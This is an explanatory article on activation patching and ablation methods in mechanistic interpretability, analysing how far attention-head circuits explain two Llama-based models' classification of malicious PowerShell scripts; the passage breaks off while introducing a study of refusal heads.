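# Completeness of attention-head circuits: how much of a language model's classification they explain

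## Attention heads, circuits and the interventions that test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field propose circuits, which are small subsets of a model's components that they think produce a particular behaviour, such as labelling a film review positive or negative. They test each hypothesis by intervening on the model, overwriting the outputs of the proposed components while it runs and recording how the answer changes.

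Intervening on the attention heads thought to drive a classification often changes the model's answer less than expected. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) overwrote a few attention heads in language models that classify PowerShell scripts, and the predicted class changed on fewer than half of the script pairs overall. Interpreting such a result requires knowing what the components are, how a language model classifies, and what each intervention tests.

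### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector starts as an embedding, which represents the token itself. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

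Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of projections of their vectors, and adds the result to the current token's stream. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms each token's vector separately and never looks across to another token. In the usual layout each block of the network has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, so that for a stream *x* entering a block with heads *h*₁ to *h*ₙ:

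*x*′ = *x* + *h*₁(*x*) + … + *h*ₙ(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can overwrite one head without changing the others in that layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the models in the PowerShell study have 32 layers of 32 heads.

Given the classification prompt "This movie was great. Sentiment:", the model produces its answer from the residual stream at the last token. Only attention can bring information about the word "great" to that position, but MLP layers can then work on it as much as the heads can.

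### Margins and flips

The network's final matrix turns the last token's vector into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it as the next token. To use the model as a classifier, a researcher ends the prompt just before the label and compares the logits of two label tokens, here "Positive" and "Negative". The margin is one label's logit minus the other's, and its sign gives the predicted class.

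Logits depend linearly on the final vector, apart from a normalisation step just before the end. Since that vector is the sum of what each component wrote to the stream, the margin also splits into one term per component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue for logit differences as the natural unit on these grounds. A component can add a fixed amount to the margin, but its effect on a probability depends on what the other components contribute. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Taking the difference also cancels the contribution of any component that raises both labels' logits equally, such as one that only makes sentiment words in general more likely.

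The following example uses invented numbers and two prompts, one with "great" and one with "terrible", modeled on a pair in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023). Head A carries the adjective's sentiment to the last token. Head B is in a later layer and uses only A's output.

| Contribution to the margin (Positive minus Negative) | "great" | "terrible" |
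|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Head B | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| All other heads and the MLP layers | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Constant lean towards "Positive" | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Margin | +6.0 | −3.0 |

The model classifies both prompts correctly. A flip is a change of the predicted class caused by an intervention, so on the "great" prompt an intervention has to push the margin from +6 to below zero. The flip rate is the share of tested cases that flip. Tigges and colleagues reported both measures. In one experiment, they used 460 pairs of phrases from film reviews and swapped the part of the internal state along one "sentiment direction" at a single layer of the model Pythia-1.4b. The output flipped 53.5 percent of the time.

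### Patching in two directions

Activation patching, or patching, replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on a paired prompt. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves the outputs, then runs it on the second and overwrites the chosen component's output with the saved one. All later components recompute from the altered residual stream. By convention, the prompt that shows the behaviour of interest is called clean, and the version altered to remove that behaviour is called corrupted.

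Denoising copies a component's clean outputs into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted outputs into the clean run to test whether the component's proper output is necessary for the behaviour. This usage is now standard, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers in training, labels its two patching modes the same way.

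With "great" as the clean prompt, noising head A changes its contribution from +2 to −1. Head B, which depends on A's output, switches from +0.5 to −0.5. The margin drops from +6 to +2, which is a large effect, but the prediction doesn't flip. Denoising head A in the "terrible" run raises the margin by the same 4 points, from −3 to +1, and the prediction flips. So head A is sufficient to turn the "terrible" prompt positive, but the "great" prompt stays positive without A's proper output. The head is the same in both tests, and the results differ because the constant lean towards "Positive" puts the "terrible" prompt closer to zero than the "great" prompt.

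In real networks the size of the shift can also differ between the directions, because components interact. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. Suppose a later component passes on a signal only if two earlier ones both supply it. Denoising either one does not restore the behaviour, since the other still holds its corrupted value, but noising either one breaks it. If one of the two is enough, denoising either restores the behaviour, and noising either has no effect. A researcher who only noises single components will therefore miss both components in the second case, even though the model uses them.

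Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value from the clean run already reflects everything upstream. The head therefore looks unnecessary. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. On their account, a successful denoising experiment finds a cross-section of the circuit, which can be much smaller than the whole.

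In either direction, patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. A component that detects the request for a sentiment label gives the same output on "great" and "terrible", so exchanging its outputs changes nothing, even if the model would do badly without it. "Corrupted" is also a slightly misleading word for the "terrible" prompt, because that prompt contains information that favours the other label. Patching from it removes head A's support for "Positive" and adds support for "Negative".

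### Path patching

When a researcher patches head A, every later component that depends on A changes too, so the result measures A's total effect but doesn't show which paths carry it. Path patching changes only what one component sends to another. In the example, giving only head B the "terrible" version of A's output, while the rest of the network keeps the "great" version, lowers the margin from +6 to +5. Changing only A's direct contribution to the logits lowers it from +6 to +3. These drops of 1 and 3 points add up to the 4-point drop from patching A outright, but in a real network the separate effects may not add up to the total.

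Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method to find out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save all outputs.
2. Do the same on the altered prompt.
3. Run the original again with every attention head frozen at its original output, except the sending head, which gets its value from the altered prompt. Save what now arrives at the receiving component.
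4. Run the original once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with that saved value, and let everything after it recompute.

In step 3, the MLP layers between sender and receiver recompute their outputs rather than staying frozen, so a "direct" path from one head to another includes whatever those layers do to the signal.

Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, look identical when one patches whole components. In the first, component A influences the output only through B. In the second, A acts on the output directly, while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the result.

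Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths through a network. A hypothesis in their format names the paths that matter. The experimenter feeds the original input along those paths and a different input along all the others, and the hypothesis predicts that the output will stay the same. For a network with two layers *f*₀ and *f*₁, each adding to the stream, the output written out in full is

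*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input *x* occurs four times, once for each path from input to output, and the experimenter can set each occurrence separately. A list of paths can express a claim such as "*f*₁ matters, but not what it receives from *f*₀", which a list of components cannot.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, so unlike patching, it doesn't need a partner prompt. Ablation variants differ in where the replacement value comes from.

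Zero ablation sets the output to zero. It is the simplest choice but probably the least reliable, because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the missing component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this and found that zero ablation gave noisy results. In the example, head A averages +0.5 over the two prompts. Setting its output to zero on the "great" prompt removes that average along with the sentiment. If head B, which never received a zero from A in training, responds with −0.5, the margin falls to +3.

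Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. A is then at its average of +0.5, B now has no signal either way and is at zero, and the margin is +4. Zero ablation took off an extra point that had nothing to do with the review's sentiment. The choice of reference set matters. An average over only positive reviews would leave A at about +2, and the ablation would remove almost nothing. Wang and colleagues faced a version of this problem because one name occurs twice in all their sentences. An average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the model uses, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

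Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another input, drawn at random from some set. It amounts to noising with a random partner instead of a matched one, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat the two terms as synonyms. Suppose the replacement for the "great" prompt is drawn from an even mix of prompts like these two. Half the time, head A gets its positive output and the margin stays at +6. The other half, it gets its negative output and the margin is +2. The average is +4, the same as for mean ablation, though no single run gives +4. The advantage of resampling is that the component really produces every value used. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer values from real prompts, partly because they tend to disturb the model less than zeros or averages do.

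Replacing A with its mean lowers the margin by 2 points, while replacing it with its "terrible" value lowers it by 4, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of replacement produced it. A value copied from another run can also conflict with the rest of the run that receives it. Partly for this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching and control patches of unrelated states.

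### What a list of heads claims

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The graph's nodes are terms in the computation, such as attention heads, neurons and embeddings, and its edges are the interactions between them. To run a circuit by itself, researchers ablate every node outside it and read off the logits. They can then compare the circuit with the full model to test how well it reproduces the behaviour alone (faithfulness) or whether it leaves out anything the model uses (completeness).

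Papers differ in what they count as a node in a circuit. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as sets of attention heads and MLP layers. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains only attention heads, 26 in total. They did not intervene on MLP layers, so those kept running in every experiment, including the ones that tested the circuit "alone". The model failed at the task when all MLP layers after the first were removed.

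A head-level circuit lists only attention heads as members, though the MLP layers still run. The list may also omit the edges, which specify which heads feed into which. Leaving out the MLP layers is reasonable when studying how information travels between tokens, and on simple text a head-level circuit can explain much of the model's behavior. Tigges and colleagues traced sentiment in templated film reviews to nine heads of GPT-2 small, and patching that circuit at the positions of the adjective and the verb flipped 97 percent of the predictions. But a list of heads does not show how much of the margin comes from other components. In the invented example, a researcher could correctly report heads A and B as a circuit, patch both from the "terrible" prompt into the "great" one, and still see the model answer "Positive" with a margin of +2.

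## Where the 15 to 49 percent figure comes from

The range comes from three experiments in which Fetterman patched different sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, while it judged whether PowerShell scripts were malicious. The three sets flipped the verdict on 11, 18 and 36 of 74 script pairs, which is 15, 24 and 49 percent. Fetterman reports these results as counts, and a blog post about the study from Fetterman's employer, Cisco, doesn't include any flip counts. The range is therefore the spread between narrower and broader sets of heads in a single model, not a margin of error or a range over different tasks.

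### Two models with a common base

The study compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity chat model from Cisco. Both were made from the same raw model, Llama 3.1-8B. Meta trained it to follow instructions, producing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Cisco team continued training the raw model on a large collection of cybersecurity text, then taught the result to follow instructions. Neither chat model is therefore a fine-tuned version of the other, although Fetterman calls them a base model and its fine-tuned version (fine-tuning is further training on more specialised data).

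A difference between the Foundation-Sec and Llama circuits could therefore come from the security text, from Cisco's instruction tuning or from Meta's. This uncertainty matters more for Fetterman's claim that Foundation-Sec inherited its circuit from Llama than for the flip rates, which compare each model with itself. Cisco notes that Foundation-Sec was not trained specifically to classify PowerShell.

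Fetterman's main interest was evasion: Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153 malicious scripts after rewrites that preserved their behaviour, while Llama missed none.

### The script pairs

PowerShell is Microsoft's scripting language for administering computers. Attackers use many of the same commands as administrators, for example to download a file, decode a string or run text as code. A classifier that looked only for these commands would label many harmless scripts as malicious.

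Fetterman therefore paired each malicious script with a benign one that contained the same suspicious command, which the study calls an indicator. The seven indicators give seven families of pairs. The scripts came from a corpus of 2,556 labelled examples, roughly half of them malicious. A cap of 12,000 characters and some matching by length kept very long scripts from dominating the results.

This produced 380 candidate pairs. Fetterman kept the 293 in which the model classified both scripts correctly before any intervention. Some scripts appear more than once, so the 293 pairs contain 456 different scripts rather than 586 and aren't fully independent.

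The filter makes a flip rate of 100 percent possible in principle. If a researcher replaced all the activity inside the model with activity from the partner script, the model would give the partner's verdict, which the filter guarantees is the opposite one. So when a pair doesn't flip, something outside the patched paths is keeping the verdict the same. The drawback is that the filter discards almost a quarter of the candidates, presumably including many of the harder ones. Fetterman suggests relaxing it in future work.

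The two scripts in a pair also differ much more than the "great" and "terrible" film reviews did. They share a command, but their web addresses, file names and structure can all differ, and patching transfers any information the chosen heads carry about these. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences between prompts when exploring a model, to identify what each component tracks, and wide differences when confirming a circuit, so that the prompts vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. They add that narrow differences make noising less sensitive. If the experiments used noising, as seems likely from the numbers, the modest flip rates are probably not due to overly similar prompts.

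### How Fetterman found and tested the heads

The search for candidate heads combined several methods:

- Fetterman looked for heads that consistently attended to suspicious commands, web addresses and the places where a script executes something.
- Coarse ablations disabled single heads or whole bands of layers, to see whether the malicious verdict weakened.
- A "malicious direction", a vector pointing from the model's representation of benign scripts to its representation of malicious ones, served to identify sites that pushed the residual stream towards malicious.
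- Fetterman then split the contribution at each of those sites into the outputs of individual heads.

In both models, this led to one early head and a group of heads in layer 12. L12H15 means head 15 in layer 12, counting from zero. The early head, L0H11, recurred in 14 of the 18 pairs Fetterman used for discovery in Llama.

The main tests then used grouped patching, which replaced the outputs of several heads at once with the same heads' outputs on the partner script. Fetterman recorded the change in the margin (the malicious logit minus the benign one) and whether the verdict flipped. In Foundation-Sec, the smallest set is a "minimal route" from L0H11 to three later heads, L12H15, L12H5 and L12H4. A second set drops L0H11 and adds L12H28, making a bundle of four heads in layer 12.

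Grouped ablation disabled the heads instead of giving them values from the partner. Disabling the four-head bundle lowered the margin by an average of 1.89 points, and disabling a larger bundle that also included L12H2 lowered it by 2.17. Fetterman reports only these averages for ablation, not flip counts, so every flip rate in the study comes from patching. Fetterman doesn't specify whether the disabled heads output zero, a mean or something else.

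Patching the four-head bundle lowered the margin by 3.82 points, about twice as much as ablating it. One would expect this if ablation only removes support for the original verdict while patching also adds support for the opposite one, as in the film-review example.

### Flip counts in the two models

Fetterman reports results on the full set of 293 pairs only for Foundation-Sec. In that model, the minimal route and the four-head bundle each flipped 87 verdicts, or 29.7 percent. They can't have flipped exactly the same pairs, because their flip rates differ in several families.

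The comparison with Llama uses a matched subset of 74 pairs. Fetterman labels the three sets minimal, stronger and diffuse.

| Set of heads | Llama: flips out of 74 | Foundation-Sec: flips out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 11 (15%) | 24 (32%) |
| Stronger | 18 (24%) | about 25 (34%) |
| Diffuse | 36 (49%) | about 25 (34%) |

Foundation-Sec's results on the subset are close to its 29.7 percent on the full set. They also barely change from row to row, though Fetterman gives the same approximate count for both larger sets and doesn't make clear whether these were separate experiments.

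Llama's results depend much more on the set of heads. Fetterman concludes that Llama's classification is spread over more heads, so a small group accounts for less of it. The strongest heads in Llama's route are L12H28, L12H4 and L12H3, but Fetterman doesn't list all the heads in the three sets, so a reader can't tell how many it took to reach 49 percent or whether the larger sets contain the smaller ones. Llama also started from a larger average margin than Foundation-Sec, so the same change in margin is less likely to flip its classification.

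With only 74 pairs, the percentages are imprecise. If the pairs are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 8 to 25 percent for the lowest result and about 38 to 60 percent for the highest. Some scripts in the full set appear in several pairs, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger. The lowest and highest results are still far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

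Fetterman reports baseline accuracy on this subset of 95.3 percent for Llama and 100 percent for Foundation-Sec. The 74 pairs have two scripts each, and 95.3 percent of 148 is 141, so Llama apparently got seven wrong, even though the filter should have removed every pair with an error. The prompt may explain the discrepancy, because the accuracy comparison used a version that told the model to consider a script's overall purpose, and the filter may have used another. Another possibility is that the filter checked only Foundation-Sec's verdicts.

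If some of Llama's pairs did start with an error, it couldn't have reached a flip rate of 100 percent. Most of the errors were on benign scripts, and activations from a benign script that Llama misclassifies as malicious are unlikely to change another verdict to benign. In the worst case, seven pairs had no real chance to flip, and excluding them raises the highest result from 49 percent to 54 percent (36 of 67). The errors wouldn't explain why the other 31 pairs didn't flip.

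### Results by command family

Fetterman breaks down Foundation-Sec's results by family for four sets of heads, but the caption contains an error. It lists the same four heads (L12H15, L12H5, L12H4 and L12H28) for both "Top-5" and "H2-free", although the two columns hold different numbers. "Top-5" is probably those four heads plus L12H2, because Fetterman elsewhere describes the H2-free set as the late bundle without L12H2.

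The flip counts and changes in margin show that the 29.7 percent result belongs to the four heads without L12H2. Multiplying each family's flip rate by its number of pairs gives 78 flips in total for "Top-5" and, within rounding, the reported 87 for "H2-free". The average change in margin, weighted by family size, is −3.81 for "Top-5" and −3.82 for "H2-free", and −3.82 is the figure Fetterman reports for the four-head bundle.

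| Family | Pairs | Minimal route | "Top-5" (probably with L12H2) | "H2-free" (four-head bundle) | "H28-free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DownloadFile | 146 | 20% | 15% | 16% | 7% |
| DownloadString | 43 | 44% | 44% | 51% | 30% |
| FromBase64String | 35 | 37% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| IEX | 25 | 32% | 32% | 44% | 16% |
| Invoke-WebRequest | 19 | 47% | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| Invoke-Expression | 18 | 50% | 50% | 56% | 44% |
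| -EncodedCommand | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | 293 | 30% | 27% | 30% | 19% |

The totals for "Top-5" and "H28-free" are reconstructed from the family rates. The caption gives "H28-free" as only three heads: L12H15, L12H4 and L12H2.

Flip rates range from 0 to 56 percent. The zero comes from the -EncodedCommand family, in which scripts pass PowerShell an encoded command. None of its seven pairs flipped with any of the four sets, and Fetterman acknowledges that the evidence for the circuit is weakest there. But even if the true flip rate were 30 percent, there would be about an 8 percent chance of no flips in seven independent pairs, so the zero alone is weak evidence that these scripts differ from the others.

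DownloadFile affects the overall result much more. It makes up half of the pairs and has a low flip rate, even though its average drop in margin is the largest of any family. Without it, the four-head bundle would flip about 44 percent of the remaining pairs rather than 30 percent. If each of the seven families counted equally, the figure would be about 35 percent. The 30 percent rate for Foundation-Sec therefore depends considerably on how many scripts of each kind were in the corpus. Fetterman gives no such breakdown for Llama, so we can't check whether its 15, 24 and 49 percent also depend on the mix.

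Fetterman's summary of which set works best for which family doesn't fully match these numbers. For example, Fetterman names the top-five bundle as the strongest for DownloadString and IEX, but the four-head bundle has a higher flip rate and a larger average effect in both families. The columns often differ by one to three pairs, so a ranking of the sets within a small family would be unreliable.

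### The direction of the patch

Fetterman describes patching as copying activations from a malicious script into a benign one and measuring how far the score moves towards malicious. But every reported average effect is negative, meaning that the patch lowered the malicious margin. That margin averaged 4.71 before patching, well above zero, as expected for malicious scripts that the model had classified correctly. Fetterman also writes that the patches "remove" most of it. Most likely, the experiments copied benign activations into malicious scripts, and a flip means that the model now judged a malicious script benign.

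The direction of the flip matters because the same heads can flip one member of a pair and not the other, as in the film-review example. If 30 percent of malicious scripts flip to benign, it doesn't follow that a similar share of benign scripts would flip to malicious.

The direction of patching also changes what the experiment tests. When a task has two labels, either script can count as the clean one, so copying benign activations into a malicious script is noising if the malicious script is the clean one and denoising if the benign script is. Each flip shows that benign outputs from a few heads can produce a benign verdict while other parts of the network still carry information from a malicious script. Fetterman instead claims that malicious outputs from these heads can recreate a malicious verdict in a benign script. Testing that would require the reverse experiment, and there are no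 separate results for it.

In Foundation-Sec, the verdict stayed malicious for roughly 70 percent of pairs even without the heads' proper outputs. The heads may have contributed a lot to the margin in those cases, but the verdict didn't depend on them alone.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that when patching a set of components changes a model's average output, this shows only that intervening on the set is sufficient to shift the output. Other sets might shift it just as well. To show that a set is necessary, a researcher has to establish that the output for a specific input would have been different without it. The paper recommends running both noising and denoising as one practical step towards this. By that standard, a flip count is more informative than an average change in margin because it records an outcome for each pair, but it doesn't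 rule out other routes to the same output.

### What the study didn't test

Fetterman defines a circuit as a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that is necessary and sufficient for the classification, but the sets in the flip counts contain only heads. Fetterman calls a route "validated" if it passes the patching and ablation tests on the 293 pairs, but doesn't state how large an effect counts as a pass. A route could therefore be validated for shifting the average margin a lot, even if most verdicts stayed the same.

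The study lacks two standard checks. Fetterman didn't run the circuit by itself to see whether it could still separate malicious from benign scripts. Fetterman also didn't test subset completeness, which involves removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing how the two behave. Without these checks, the flip counts show that something outside the patched heads often sustains the verdict, but not what it is. Fetterman's separate analysis of the evasion cases points to MLP layers that reverse the heads' signal, but that analysis covers rewritten scripts, not the pairs used to measure the flip rates.

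Fetterman also reports no control that patches four randomly chosen heads in layer 12, so it is unclear how many of the 87 flips depend on these particular heads and how many would follow from patching any four. The pairs used to find the heads may also overlap with the pairs used to test them, which would tend to exaggerate the heads' effect. Fetterman lists a more independent validation design among the next steps.

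## Why the share of flips differs from the share of the margin

In Foundation-Sec, patching the minimal route lowered the average margin of the malicious scripts from 4.71 to 1.10. By that measure the route accounts for 77 percent of the margin, but patching it flipped the verdict on only 29.7 percent of pairs. The two shares differ because a verdict flips only when a script's margin crosses zero, while any change in a margin affects the average.

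Let *mᵢ* be the margin of malicious script *i* before patching and *dᵢ* the amount by which patching lowers it. The script flips when *dᵢ* is larger than *mᵢ*, so:

flip rate = share of pairs with *dᵢ* > *mᵢ*

margin share = (mean of *d*) ÷ (mean of *m*)

The flip rate counts only scripts whose margin changes sign, so it includes a fall from +0.1 to −0.1 but not one from +9 to +0.1.

| Set of heads | Average drop | Share of average margin | Flip rate |
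|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec, minimal route (293 pairs) | 3.61 | 77% | 30% |
| Foundation-Sec, four-head bundle (293 pairs) | 3.82 | 81% | 30% |
| Llama, minimal (74 pairs) | 4.87 | about 60% | 15% |
| Llama, stronger (74 pairs) | 5.45 | about 67% | 24% |
| Llama, diffuse (74 pairs) | 6.16 | about 76% | 49% |

Foundation-Sec's minimal route and Llama's diffuse set removed almost the same share of the margin, but the diffuse set flipped far more verdicts. Within Llama, going from the stronger set to the diffuse set increased the average drop by only 0.7 points but doubled the number of flips. Many scripts' margins may already have been close to zero after the stronger patch, or the extra drop may have fallen mostly on the scripts that flipped, and the averages are consistent with both explanations.

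Llama's margin shares are less certain than Foundation-Sec's because they use an average malicious margin of 8.15, and Fetterman doesn't state which scripts or prompt that average covers. It appears in a passage comparing the two models on the 74 pairs. The same passage gives Foundation-Sec an average of 3.75 instead of 4.71, so these averages evidently don't come from the 293-pair baseline. They probably come from the 74 pairs, but the patching may have used a different prompt. If Llama's true average were 7, its three shares would be about 70, 78 and 88 percent.

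### A worked example

As an example, five invented scripts have margins of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9.5, which average 4.7. Each intervention below lowers that average to about 1.1, much as the minimal route did in Foundation-Sec.

| Intervention | Margins afterwards | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3.6 from each | −2.6, −1.6, 0.4, 3.4, 5.9 | 2 of 5 |
| Remove 77 percent of each | 0.23, 0.46, 0.92, 1.61, 2.19 | 0 of 5 |
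| Subtract 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 2 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 7.5 | 4 of 5 |

Removing the same percentage of every margin would flip nothing, even at 99 percent, because each remaining margin would still be positive. The same average drop can therefore flip anywhere from none to four out of five of the scripts, depending on how it is distributed among them.

Foundation-Sec's results by command family show the same effect. Patching the minimal route lowered the margin of DownloadFile scripts by 4.84 points on average and flipped 20 percent of them. Invoke-Expression scripts lost only 1.46 points on average, but half of them flipped. DownloadFile scripts probably flipped less often because their margins started much further from zero. If every script had lost its family's average, 80 percent of the DownloadFile scripts would have started at 4.84 or above, and half of the Invoke-Expression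 scripts below 1.46. The seven -EncodedCommand scripts lost 1.41 points on average, almost as much as the Invoke-Expression scripts, but none of them flipped.

The drops can't have been equal within a family, though. The four-head bundle lowered the DownloadFile margins by 5.05 points, more than the minimal route did, but it flipped fewer of the scripts, only 16 percent. If each patch had lowered every script's margin by the same amount, the patch with the larger drop would have flipped every script that the other did. So the patches must have affected some DownloadFile scripts much more than others.

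A family's flip rate is therefore a poor guide to how much the heads contribute in that family. Invoke-Expression has the highest flip rate, but patching shifts the margin by the most points in DownloadFile. Listing each pair's margin before and after patching would show both the size of the effect and how close each verdict came to changing.

### Accuracy and margin in other models

The same discrepancy appears in experiments that ablate heads and measure accuracy. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, mean-ablated groups of heads in three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. On four simple tasks, Xu measured both top-1 accuracy (how often the correct token has the highest logit) and the margin between correct and incorrect answers.

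In one task, the model must complete sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1632 to the year 16" with a later year. OLMo 1B was correct 99.6 percent of the time, with an average margin of about 5.0. Xu ablated the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the starting year. The margin fell by 1.98 points, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. In Pythia 1B, ablating five heads chosen the same way cut accuracy by 69 percentage points.

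OLMoE, a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, provides a second case. On the "Mary and John" task, ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name reduced the margin from +3.95 to +0.95 without lowering accuracy. This 76 percent loss is close to the margin share of Foundation-Sec's minimal route. But this case is weaker evidence than the one about years, because OLMoE ranked the correct name first on only 58.6 percent of prompts before the ablation. Function words and punctuation often outranked both names. On the other prompts, the order of the two names could have reversed without affecting top-1 accuracy.

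Pythia is at the opposite extreme, where even an average drop larger than the average margin doesn't flip every prompt. When Xu ablated two groups of late heads together, the average margin on the names task fell from +4.00 to −0.47, a loss of 112 percent, but the correct name still came first on 37.6 percent of prompts.

Xu concludes that top-1 accuracy is the wrong primary metric for ablation studies and that researchers should report the change in margin alongside it. Xu also suggests that some abilities are redundant and spread out, so that removing the main heads weakens the answer without changing it. The margin results alone don't establish this, because removing a component that supplies two points of a five-point margin still leaves three points and the same answer, even if no other component could replace it.

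Accuracy is least informative near 0 and 100 percent, as Huang (2026) found with GPT-2 small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* The model scored 99.5 percent on a task that required copying a word from a repeated sequence, and 0 percent on simple additions. Accuracy can't fall below 0 percent, and at 99.5 percent it can reveal severe damage but not a loss of confidence that leaves the top token unchanged. The log-probability of the correct answer varied in both settings, so Huang used it to select and test heads.

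Fetterman's filter puts the PowerShell experiments at the upper end of this scale, because it keeps only pairs that the model classified correctly. On such pairs, the flip rate is the error rate after patching. That rate is useful to a security team running the classifier, because the team acts on the verdict and not on the logits, but it is much less useful for estimating how much the heads contribute to that verdict.

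### Why the ceiling is 100 percent

Replacing every activation with the partner's would flip every pair, since the filter ensures that the partner's verdict is the opposite. Replacing only the attention heads' outputs and leaving the MLP layers unpatched could also flip every pair, although it might take all 1,024 heads. This requires both prompts to end with the same token, as they would in a shared template, so that the residual stream at that token starts from the same embedding in both runs. Once the researcher replaces all head outputs there, the first MLP layer receives the same input as in the partner's run and computes the same output. The next layer then also starts from the partner's vector, as does every layer after it.

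This ceiling applies to patching but not to ablation. If a researcher replaced every activation with a constant, the model would give the same verdict on every script. In a test set of only malicious scripts, either all or none would flip, depending on which verdict the constant produced.

The margin share also needs a suitable denominator. A drop of 100 percent of the original margin brings the average margin to zero, but complete patching takes it past zero to the partner prompt's value. In the film-review example, the margin is +6 on the "great" prompt and −3 on the "terrible" one, so complete patching lowers it by 9 points. Patching heads A and B lowers it by 4 points, which is 67 percent of the original margin but 44 percent of the distance to the partner prompt's value.

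The 77 percent for Foundation-Sec's minimal route is a share of the original margin. If the benign scripts had an average margin of −4.71, the mirror image of the malicious scripts' average, the route would cover only 38 percent of the distance between the two averages. In a mirror-image pair, a patch has to cover more than half of the distance to flip the classification. Part of the difference between 77 and 30 percent may therefore come from using the original margin as the denominator, which makes the heads' contribution look larger.

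### From "49 percent flipped" to "51 percent unexplained"

Llama's highest flip rate of 49 percent does not mean that the patched heads explain 49 percent of its classification and something else explains the other 51. That inference correctly assumes that replacing everything should flip every pair, apart from the few that Llama may have misclassified at the start, but its other premises are false.

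The inference assumes that the heads contributed nothing in the pairs that kept their verdict, which the DownloadFile results make very unlikely for Foundation-Sec. The minimal route flipped the verdict on about 29 of the 146 DownloadFile scripts. If the other 117 had lost nothing, those 29 would have had to lose about 24 points each to produce the average drop of 4.84, and 24 points is five times the average starting margin in the study. Many of the verdicts that held most likely did so with a much smaller margin than before.

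Treating the share of flips as the share explained also assumes that the heads fully account for the pairs that did flip. Suppose a malicious script has a margin of +1 and its benign partner has −8. A patch that lowers the margin by 1.1 points flips the verdict but covers only 12 percent of the 9-point gap between them. When a script's margin starts close to zero, a flip is weak evidence that the heads account for most of the gap.

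Finally, the two percentages add up to 100 only if patching everything except the heads would flip exactly the pairs that the heads did not. The film-review example shows why this need not happen:

| What the researcher patches | "great" prompt (starts at +6) | "terrible" prompt (starts at −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads A and B | +2, no flip | +1, flip |
| All other heads and the MLP layers | +1, no flip | +2, flip |
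| Everything | −3, flip | +6, flip |

The components contribute the same amounts to the margin on both prompts, but the "terrible" prompt starts with a margin closer to zero. Either group alone is therefore enough to flip the verdict on the "terrible" prompt, while neither is enough on the "great" prompt. Reading flip rates as shares of an explanation would imply that each group explains 100 percent of the verdict on "terrible" and 0 percent on "great".

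### The direction of patching

In this example, heads A and B shift the margin by 4 points in either direction, and only the flips differ. In real models, the size of the shift can also depend on the direction.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, measured this in six chat models that refuse harmful requests. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by as little as one word, such as requests for instructions to make a bomb and to make a model. They identified two groups of attention heads. Detection heads are those whose attention to the differing word rises most when that word is harmful. Refusal heads are those whose output, while the model writes its response, points most strongly along a "refusal direction" in the residual stream. This direction is the average difference between the model's internal states when it responds to the harmful prompts and to the neutral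 ones.

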